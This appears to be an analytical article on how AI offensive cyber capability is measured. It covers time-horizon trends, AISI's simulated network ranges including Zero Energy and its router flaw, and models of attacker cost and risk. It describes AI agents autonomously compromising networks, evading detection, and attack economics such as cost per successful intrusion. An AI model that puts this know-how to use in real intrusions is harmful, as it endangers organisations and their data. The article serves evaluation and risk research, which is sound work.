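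That is close to AISI's own 4.7 months, which is some evidence that the cyber result isn't a quirk of AISI's tasks. The two series share a method, though, so a flaw in it would affect both. Nguyen and Fithian found one such flaw in METR's data. When they replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, difficulty for AI models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If AISI's suite has a similar flat stretch, a model could double its horizon more than once within that range with little real improvement.

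Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, independently measured time horizons on cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It estimated that the time horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. Open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind.

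An earlier, smaller study, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks, lasting from half a second to 25 hours. It found that the length of task models could complete doubled about every five months. Peters called the study a rough research note and listed its weaknesses in a follow-up, *extending cyber task horizons*. Each model got one try per task, the human completion times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions.

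| Series | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | Cyber | Earlier models | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters | Cyber | About five years to mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
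| METR | Software | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, as calculated by AISI | Software | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The doubling times since 2023 or 2024 are all between four and six months, but estimates of the horizon itself differ far more. Peters put the 50% horizon of the best models in mid-2025 at six minutes, while AISI put it at over an hour. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) put the 50% horizon at about an hour of a median participant's effort, based on a public hacking contest in March 2025 in which two outside teams entered four AI agents.

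Differences between the models alone can't explain a tenfold gap between measurements made within a few months of each other. The contest teams had built their agents to compete, whereas Peters gave each model a single try. The horizon also depends on whose time is used to measure task length. If a median contestant needs an hour for a challenge that an expert finishes in 20 minutes, the same agent's horizon is three times as long when measured by the contestant's time. *Cybench* (2024) instead used the time human teams took during professional-level competitions. The hardest task that agents solved without hints had taken those teams 11 minutes, while the hardest in the set had taken nearly 25 hours.

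A bias like this distorts a growth rate much less. If every human time in a suite is three times too long, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if the bias were worse for long tasks than for short ones. A claim that horizons double every few months is therefore more reliable than a claim that some model has a horizon of three hours.

### Where the task suite runs out

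Only six tasks in AISI's suite take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measurements of how long they take people. Even with the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

The fitted curve crosses 80% only if the model fails some tasks. When a model passes nearly every task up to 12 hours, its 80% horizon lies beyond the longest tasks and has to be extrapolated, so AISI's error bars for the two models extend very far upwards. The lower end is also uncertain, despite the perfect score. If the six tasks were a random sample, a model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six.

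METR has the same problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to longer tasks and follows METR's rule of leaving out any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. METR last added a model, Claude Mythos, to its chart in May 2026.

AISI keeps the 2.5 million token cap partly because success rates would already be too high to calculate a horizon without it. The cap also gives old and new models the same allowance, which makes them easier to compare. However, it makes the horizons understate what the models can do, and the gap has probably grown, since AISI finds that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets. In AISI's cyber ranges, an agent may use up to 100 million tokens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million in its median run on the newest range, about 29 times the cap.

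In the Lyptus study, raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. That equals about ten months of progress at the study's growth rate, but the size of the gain is doubtful. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, so it got a second try as well as more tokens. The summary also lists no task longer than seven hours, which would make 10.5 hours an extrapolation.

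Results under a fixed token cap still depend on the scaffold. AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a single model. The new version reached a 25% success rate on a set of development tasks with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed. An attacker with a good scaffold could therefore get far more out of 2.5 million tokens than AISI does with its simple one.

### What human time stands for

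The time a task takes a person is a substitute for its difficulty, and sometimes a bad one. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Ord's examples are simple spatial puzzles, which can defeat a model, and rote mathematics, which would take a person a very long time. Hacking includes both kinds of task. Searching a huge number of files for one password is slow for a person mainly because it is tedious, and a test suite with many long tasks like this would inflate models' time horizons. In one hacking contest, Claude lost track of what it was doing because of animated fish that would have delayed a person by a few seconds.

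AISI uses the measure anyway because it can use it to track trends in autonomy, and because it considers timed human work a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. This defence is reasonable, since a label such as "expert-level" depends on who assigns it and a bare success rate depends on which tasks are in the set. Anyone who doubts a figure for human time can check it by hiring more experts and timing them.

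A three-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for three hours, and agents that do the same work vary greatly in running time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into AISI's newest range in every completed run, but GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 15.4 hours.

A time horizon also doesn't measure harm, which depends on what the target holds and how well its owners defend it. AISI's tasks include neither. At the freight company in the earlier example, typing a stored password into the right machine takes a minute and gives access to the customer database, while a 12-hour reverse-engineering exercise may give access to nothing of value.

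AISI's more recent statements about the pace of progress draw on evidence other than time horizons. In December 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow down. AISI was commenting on the result on the new cyber range, which doesn't produce a time horizon. AISI had explained in May that it had only two ranges, too few to fit a curve.

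## Measuring autonomy in simulated networks

A cyber range gives an agent one long task, whereas a time horizon summarises an agent's results on many separate tasks. In AISI's ranges, the agent works without help towards an objective such as a protected piece of data.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's testing, criticises capture-the-flag exercises as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring a real intruder must avoid. The ranges it describes combine different operating systems, a realistic network layout and defensive tools, but the first two ranges for which AISI published results had no defensive tools.

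### Building and scoring a range

An agent's starting position determines which parts of an attack a range can test. An agent that starts inside the network doesn't have to find a way in. AISI's first two ranges both assume the attacker already has access to the network, so success in them isn't evidence that an agent could break in from the internet.

The objective must be something the evaluator can check, such as control of the whole network or possession of one secret. In these two ranges, the designers also planted a route to the objective, a series of weaknesses that a capable attacker could exploit in turn. Because they knew the route, they could divide it into steps, count how many the agent completed and mark the most important ones as milestones.

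The evaluator also sets a token budget, and a run ends when the agent reaches the objective or uses up the budget. One run isn't enough, because the same agent may do well on one attempt and badly on the next. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that results varied widely from run to run. AISI gave its strongest models ten runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. If an agent finishes three of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%.

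AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the objective. Suppose two agents each average 16 steps out of 32 over ten runs. One gets stuck after step 16 every time, while the other finishes five runs and fails at the first step in the rest. An attacker would much prefer the second agent, which takes over the network half the time, but the average doesn't distinguish them.

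Counting only completed runs hides the progress of agents that don't yet finish. A rise in the average number of steps completed, from 2 to 30 for example, gives some warning that agents are close to finishing.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its first two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in a factory or power station.

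With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The gains were log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, so an extra 10 million tokens helped much less at 90 million than at 10 million. An attacker can get these gains by paying for more tokens, which takes no technical skill.

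By April 2026, AISI had measured an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. If another tenfold increase added the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 would average about 22 with a billion tokens. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, averaged 22 steps with 100 million. By this rough estimate, about two months of progress in models raised the average by as much as ten times the tokens would have.

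The best single run in the earlier study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole attack. The run therefore covered more than two thirds of the steps but less than half of the work. By AISI's estimate, an expert would need about 16 minutes for each step the agent completed and about 48 minutes for each of the ten that remained. An agent that averages half of the steps has probably done much less than half of the attack. (The time estimates are themselves loose, since AISI's April post gives 20 hours for the whole attack.)

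Agents made much less progress in Cooling Tower. The most recent models in the study were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7, and no run got further than 3.

These scores don't establish that the models were bad at attacking industrial equipment, because an agent that gets stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections is never tested on that equipment. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April got stuck in those sections and failed to finish Cooling Tower too. *AgentCyberRange* found comparable weaknesses in its own networks, where agents overlooked less obvious places to attack and struggled with long chains of steps after getting in.

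### The first completed attacks

Opus 4.6 didn't finish The Last Ones in any of its 10 runs with 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs, the first completions by any model.

Combining the average with the completion count shows that most of Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete runs. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps in total, and the complete runs account for 96 of these. The seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

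The failed runs also ended later than the simple formula for chains of steps predicts. If every step were equally hard, an agent that finishes 30% of its runs would complete about 12 steps on average in its failed runs. The later steps therefore seem to be harder than the earlier ones, as the estimates of human time also suggest. A constant success rate of 96% per step conveniently summarizes Mythos Preview's result, but the model probably did better than that on the early steps and worse on some of the later ones.

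OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it finished in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later comparison gives 3 of 10. With so few runs, either figure is consistent with GPT-5.5 being about as capable as the first version of Mythos Preview. Their average pass rates on AISI's expert-level narrow tasks were also close, at 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

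According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks these abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming. If so, developers may produce models that can hack without training them to do so.

AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The improvement from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because if the checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that its estimates of the most advanced capabilities can change noticeably even when no new model is released.

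In April, AISI had concluded that the completed runs showed Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one. AISI also expected that ranges without defences would stop being hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

### Many scenarios instead of one network

A score from one or two networks depends heavily on what their designers included. CyScenarioBench, the test from Irregular, uses a collection of scenarios instead. Irregular starts with real incidents and identifies the decisions and constraints the attackers faced. It arranges these in attack trees, which are diagrams of the alternative routes to an objective and what each step requires. It then builds new networks around the trees and keeps the networks private, so that a model can't succeed by remembering a published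 solution.

CyScenarioBench can test one skill, one branch of an attack tree or a full campaign with several possible routes. Irregular also records how agents fail, for example by choosing the wrong branch, following a plan that leads to a dead end or making false assumptions about the network. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, or simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived.

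These features make the scenarios more realistic than an empty network. Irregular acknowledges that a simulation can't reproduce the full complexity of a real organisation, and that its measures of how errors build up over a long task are coarse. Keeping the scenarios private also prevents outsiders from judging how difficult they are.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested the same two models on a single, much harder network and found a far larger difference between them.

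### Zero Energy, a network with no planted route

After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for the hardest range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* and an accompanying technical report.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way through a carefully designed network when nobody has deliberately left one.

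According to Help Net Security, the network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each has its own installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions on Windows computers, so an attacker who takes over the corporate part doesn't automatically control the research part. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection monitors the machines for malicious activity.

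The agent started on a machine connected to the network, with standard security tools but no login details for the company's systems. Its objective was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can sometimes use it to log in without knowing the password. AISI told the models the objective but gave them no hints.

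Without a planted route, nobody could be sure beforehand that the network had a way through. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible. The designers also had no predetermined list of steps to count. A run succeeded only if the model produced the correct hash, so a model that got most of the way would score the same as one that got nowhere.

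### The results

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Help Net Security give the main figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

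An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and counting it as a failure would change little. The perfect scores don't prove perfect reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. Even so, both Astra models were far more consistent on this range than the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had been on The Last Ones.

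When two models succeed every time, they can still be compared by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much. An attacker can also run several copies at once. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and some of the twelve runs must have overlapped, because together they must have taken at least 124 hours and four days have only 96.

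The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models is probably overstated on Zero Energy, because a single obstacle that stops only the older model would be enough to produce it. On CyScenarioBench, which averages over different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded a little more than twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still a large improvement between two generations, but GPT-6 Astra also failed about 41% of the time, so its perfect record on one network shouldn't be taken as its success rate on others.

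### Original research during an attack

AISI paid particular attention to how the Astra models got through the simulated network. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses about the protected services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned on different systems, and they built their own tools or repaired ones that didn't work. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and The Jakarta Post quotes it as suggesting that the models may be better at solving problems on their own than previous models.

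An agent that can do this has a form of autonomy that The Last Ones hardly tested. In that range, the designers had made sure a route existed, and the agent had to recognise and exploit each weakness. In Zero Energy, the agent had to work out what might be possible and then find out whether it was. With such an agent, the attacker at the freight company wouldn't need to know of a forgotten server or even be sure that the company had made a mistake.

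The absence of such behaviour from earlier ranges is weaker evidence of a change than it seems, because an agent has little reason to do original research when someone has planted an easier way in. Older models might have tried some of the same things in a network like Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there is better evidence of a change, because whatever that model tried wasn't enough.

### A forecast that came out wrong

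Zero Energy took five months to design and build, and two models released in 2026 solved the range the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released that year would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts. Before April, no publicly released model had finished the cyber range The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved a considerably harder range in every run it completed.

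A missed forecast is a different kind of evidence from a high score. Specialists who knew the network and had watched models improve all year thought the result was out of reach. However, their prediction was about the range they had meant to build, and a set-up mistake made the range they tested easier.

### How much the test conditions matter

AISI disabled the safeguards that make the public versions of these models refuse harmful cyber requests. This was the right choice for estimating the models' autonomy, because a refusal would have concealed what they can do. An estimate of how many people could carry out such an attack would also have to account for the safeguards, which are an important barrier and might stop an ordinary user of the public versions.

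The range had automated endpoint protection, which makes it harder than The Last Ones, but it had no security team, and no people or AI systems responded to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have given a security team more than 15 hours to notice something unusual and shut the attacker out. The models' experiments might also have set off alarms that nobody was there to see. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

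AISI also had to switch off some Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, isolates login secrets from the rest of the operating system. Since the objective was to obtain a login secret, this omission could matter more than most, although its effect depends on which route each run took. A model that can run experiments and change its approach might also have found a way around Credential Guard, but only a test with the protections switched on could show whether their absence affected the results.

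The systems also lacked recent security updates. Their patches dated from before September 2026, more than two months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer updates might have closed some of the routes the models used. The models had no internet access during the test, so they couldn't look up newly published flaws, though they could have learned about older ones in training. Many real organisations are slow to install updates, so the outdated patches were less unrealistic than the missing security team.

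Other differences from a real company are harder to assess. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while AISI notes that most organisations depend on cloud services. A real network could be easier to attack because Zero Energy had no real users, whose mistakes can help an attacker, and none of the forgotten old systems that often provide an easy way in. But an intruder in a larger network would have more to search. The models also only had to obtain one password hash, while a thief would have to find the valuable data and copy it out as well.

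AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' capabilities. A better scaffold, a larger budget or occasional human guidance could improve performance, which is a good reason to think the models could do more in the same network. But the test conditions made that network easier to attack, so the floor may not apply to a company with an alert security team and all its protections switched on.

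### The misconfigured router

The most serious problem was a mistake in the range's router. AISI had intended the models to break into the network's outer machines first and then work inwards. The mistake let them reach protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that manage accounts and permissions) directly from their starting machine. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that the model "unintentionally started the evaluation from a position of assumed compromise", although it still had no login details.

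Security testers often start from assumed compromise. They begin inside a network, as if an employee had already opened a malicious attachment, and find out how far an intruder could get. The Astra runs are useful evidence about that situation because they show that, in this network, an agent with access to the internal systems could take control of the best-protected part without a starting password, a planted weakness or human help.

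The runs are not evidence that the models could have broken in from outside. If they got past the outer machines only half the time, they would finish about half of their runs on the intended range instead of all of them. They would also need more time and tokens, so the median costs of $168 and $429 are probably too low for the full attack.

The router can fairly be described as an ordinary weakness, since AISI didn't plant it, real networks contain similar mistakes, and a human intruder would exploit one. But it weakens the description of the network as hardened, because the outer boundary had a hole even though the internal controls were strong. AISI's summary, that the models can autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened network with no known attack path, is accurate only for an attacker who is already inside.

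The comparison with The Last Ones holds up better. That range also gave the agent access to the network at the start, so the mistake made the two starting positions more alike. In April, the best model finished 3 of 10 attacks on a weakly defended network with a planted route. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra finished every attack on a network with much stronger internal controls and no planted route. The router doesn't account for that improvement. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds up if that model faced the same misconfigured network, because it would have had the same advantage and still failed.

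AISI's observation about original research also holds, because the models still had to get from the internal services to the administrator's password hash, and the mistake gave them no credentials for doing so. The evidence that AISI's forecast was wrong is weaker. The models compromised its range much sooner than it expected, but nobody knows whether they would also have compromised the range it had meant to build.

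According to Constantin, AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's definition of that level includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, so the quality of Zero Energy's defences affects how well the results support OpenAI's rating, as well as AISI's own conclusions.

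AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test models starting both outside and inside it. It also expects to test models from other companies. If the Astra models succeed as often from outside as they did from inside, the router mistake made little difference. If they succeed much less often, getting in was the harder part of the attack, and the December result did not include it.

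## From a test result to an estimate of risk

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run, but that result alone isn't enough to estimate how likely a company is to lose its data next year. The estimate also depends on who would use such a model, how often they would attack, which targets they would choose, how many attacks would succeed and how much harm each success would do.

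*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation SaferAI, uses four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected damage is $20 million. An AI model that doubled every factor would raise it to $320 million. Of the four factors, a cyber range measures only the chance of success, and only on one network.

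### The case against relying on capability scores

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a capability score alone is a poor guide to risk. It starts from the standard view that assessing risk means identifying a hazard, then estimating its frequency and consequences. Writing a test of malware development, for example, identifies a hazard. Running the test helps estimate its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works.

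How often attacks happen also depends on what attackers choose to do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many more people can attack with it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point out that attackers have often ignored capabilities that worried researchers. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. Another count of phishing attacks fell suddenly when a provider of free domain names shut down, which suggests that writing the emails was not the main difficulty. Convincing prose may be the wrong thing to test, since some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious so that only the most gullible people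 reply. This evidence is only suggestive, and they acknowledge that attackers might simply be adopting AI gradually.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then wrote 100 realistic requests for technical help with an attack. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of them and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk to be moderate, because a chatbot that answers questions didn't let attackers work on a much larger scale, and people needed technical knowledge to use the answers.

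Some of the facts behind that judgement don't hold for current agents. In early 2025, agents often needed custom scaffolds that took great skill to build. Sperisen and colleagues tested Claude Code, an off-the-shelf commercial product, and conclude that anybody who can install it can now solve their challenges. The challenges were exercises rather than attacks on real companies, but the results weaken the premise that beginners can't complete an attack. The premise that attackers are slow to adopt AI has weakened too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

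The main argument still holds because an estimate of risk is still needed, even though these results change what goes into it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves expected the risk to rise if attackers could automate more of the work or if a much more accurate open-weight model appeared.

The advice to assess likely adoption and harm before building a test is harder to defend. The paper discusses the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. In 2026, even AISI underestimated the models that would be ready to attack Zero Energy, which supports the objection.

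### Finding the costliest stage

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, connect test results to risk through attackers' costs. They compare their method to measuring inflation, for which statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. Their basket contains typical attacks:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which makes a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic
- interception of other people's communications
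- SQL injection, in which the attacker slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about

They chose attacks that are common, harmful and likely to become easier with AI. One of their sources was a collection of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, compiled by Google's Threat Intelligence Group.

For each kind of attack, they look for the bottleneck, the stage attackers find hardest to get past. They consider how much time, labour and specialist knowledge each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. They then test whether a model makes the bottleneck easier to get past. A model that only speeds up an easy stage could score well on an ordinary test but barely change the number of attacks.

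DeepMind's researchers and outside partners wrote 50 new challenges aimed at these bottlenecks and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per attempt. The model solved 8 of the 10 easiest challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges in avoiding detection and covering tracks, 30% of those in malware development, 11% of those in gathering information and 6% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it did best at avoiding detection because those tasks rarely need a long series of exactly correct commands.

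*Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities on their own. That conclusion is out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack a year later. The method is less dated, but the 12,000 attempts show what attackers tried to use AI for, and those may not be the steps where their attacks usually fail.

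### One bottleneck or the whole chain

Even when a model removes the largest bottleneck in an attack, the remaining human work limits how much more often a team can attack. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 60 hours to find and exploit a way in. If a model does that stage with almost no human work, 40 hours remain, so the same team can attack two and a half times as often. If an agent does everything except one hour of checking, the team can attack 100 times as often.

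The two models also help different people. A group that can do everything except write exploits needs only a model that writes them. A beginner who can't do any of the stages gets little from that model, because he would be stuck once inside the network. He needs an agent that can carry out every stage.

When a model gets better at most stages of an attack, the stage where it doesn't improve becomes the bottleneck. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a set of narrow cyber tasks. The average success rate in simulated network attacks rose from 94% for Sol to 100% for Astra. It rose from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection. If an attack required one task of each kind and the results were independent, the chance of completing it would rise from 41% to 52%. Every remaining failure would then come from evasion, and further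 progress in exploitation wouldn't help.

### Putting numbers on the estimate

Murray and colleagues applied their four factors to nine scenarios, including ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They first used past incidents and threat reports to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into tactics and multiplied the chances of completing each tactic, given that the attacker had completed the one before.

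The researchers then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench and from Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), which uses 40 real software flaws whose finders earned rewards of $10 to $30,485. Nine security experts gave estimates for the small-business ransomware scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the range of estimates to produce a range of expected annual losses. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the procedure.

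In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. All four factors contributed, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

The experts' disagreements are a good reason for that caution. The human experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The two groups' predicted increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The model's estimates are therefore least certain for how many people would attack and how often, which are the factors that autonomy is likely to change most.

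### How autonomy changes each factor

As the freight company example showed, autonomy increases both the number of potential attackers and how often each can attack. Zero Energy took a median of 15.4 hours, so at that pace one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could make about 47 attempts in a 30-day month. Ten copies could make about 470, for roughly $79,000 in tokens.

Autonomy can also make an intrusion last longer. An agent with a foothold could check every few hours for new passwords and find another way in if a defender shut it out. Human intruders do this too, but they only have time to watch a limited number of victims. Longer access lets the attacker steal more, which increases the damage. Flynn and colleagues note that evaluations often overlook persistence, so test scores are little help in estimating the size of that increase.

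An attack is more likely to succeed if the agent finishes before the defenders react. A security team that takes four hours to respond to an alarm would be too late to stop a one-hour attack, but it could interrupt a 15-hour one. A faster model may therefore be more dangerous even if it can't break into anything new.

Finally, cheaper attacks make poorer targets worth attacking. If an intrusion costs $10,000 in labour and succeeds half the time, a success has to bring in more than $20,000 for the attacker to profit, so a dental practice that could pay a ransom of only $5,000 is not worth attacking. If an agent lowers the cost per success to $3,000, attacking the practice becomes profitable. The average damage per attack could then fall while the total damage rises, so an estimate that uses the average from past attacks may be wrong.

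### What a successful attack might cost

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report the expected cost of a success. Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker can expect to pay only about $100 for a success if each run costs $1.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, a figure based on public prices according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Nobody has measured how often the model would succeed against real companies. If 5% of its attempts succeeded, an attacker would need an average of 20 attempts per success, at a cost of $168 / 0.05 = $3,360.

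The 5% is only an assumption, so the table below includes other rates. It also shows what happens if each attempt needs some skilled human help, at an assumed $100 an hour.

| Attempts that succeed on real networks | Cost per success, no human help | One hour of help per attempt | Ten hours of help per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $336 | $536 | $2,336 |
| 20% | $840 | $1,340 | $5,840 |
| 5% | $3,360 | $5,360 | $23,360 |
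| 1% | $16,800 | $26,800 | $116,800 |
| 0.1% | $168,000 | $268,000 | $1,168,000 |

The success rate and the amount of human help both greatly affect the cost of a successful attack. Ten hours of help per attempt makes a success about seven times as expensive, and cheaper tokens would do little to reduce that cost. Attacks become cheap only when the agent can work almost alone, so the estimate depends heavily on autonomy.

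A 5% success rate could also mean different things. The agent might always break into one company in 20 and never into the others. An attacker who would accept any victim would still pay $3,360 per success on average, but one who wanted a particular company would probably never get in. If every attempt on every company instead had an independent 5% chance, an attacker could keep trying the same company and would have a 95% chance of at least one success after 59 attempts, at a cost of about $9,900.

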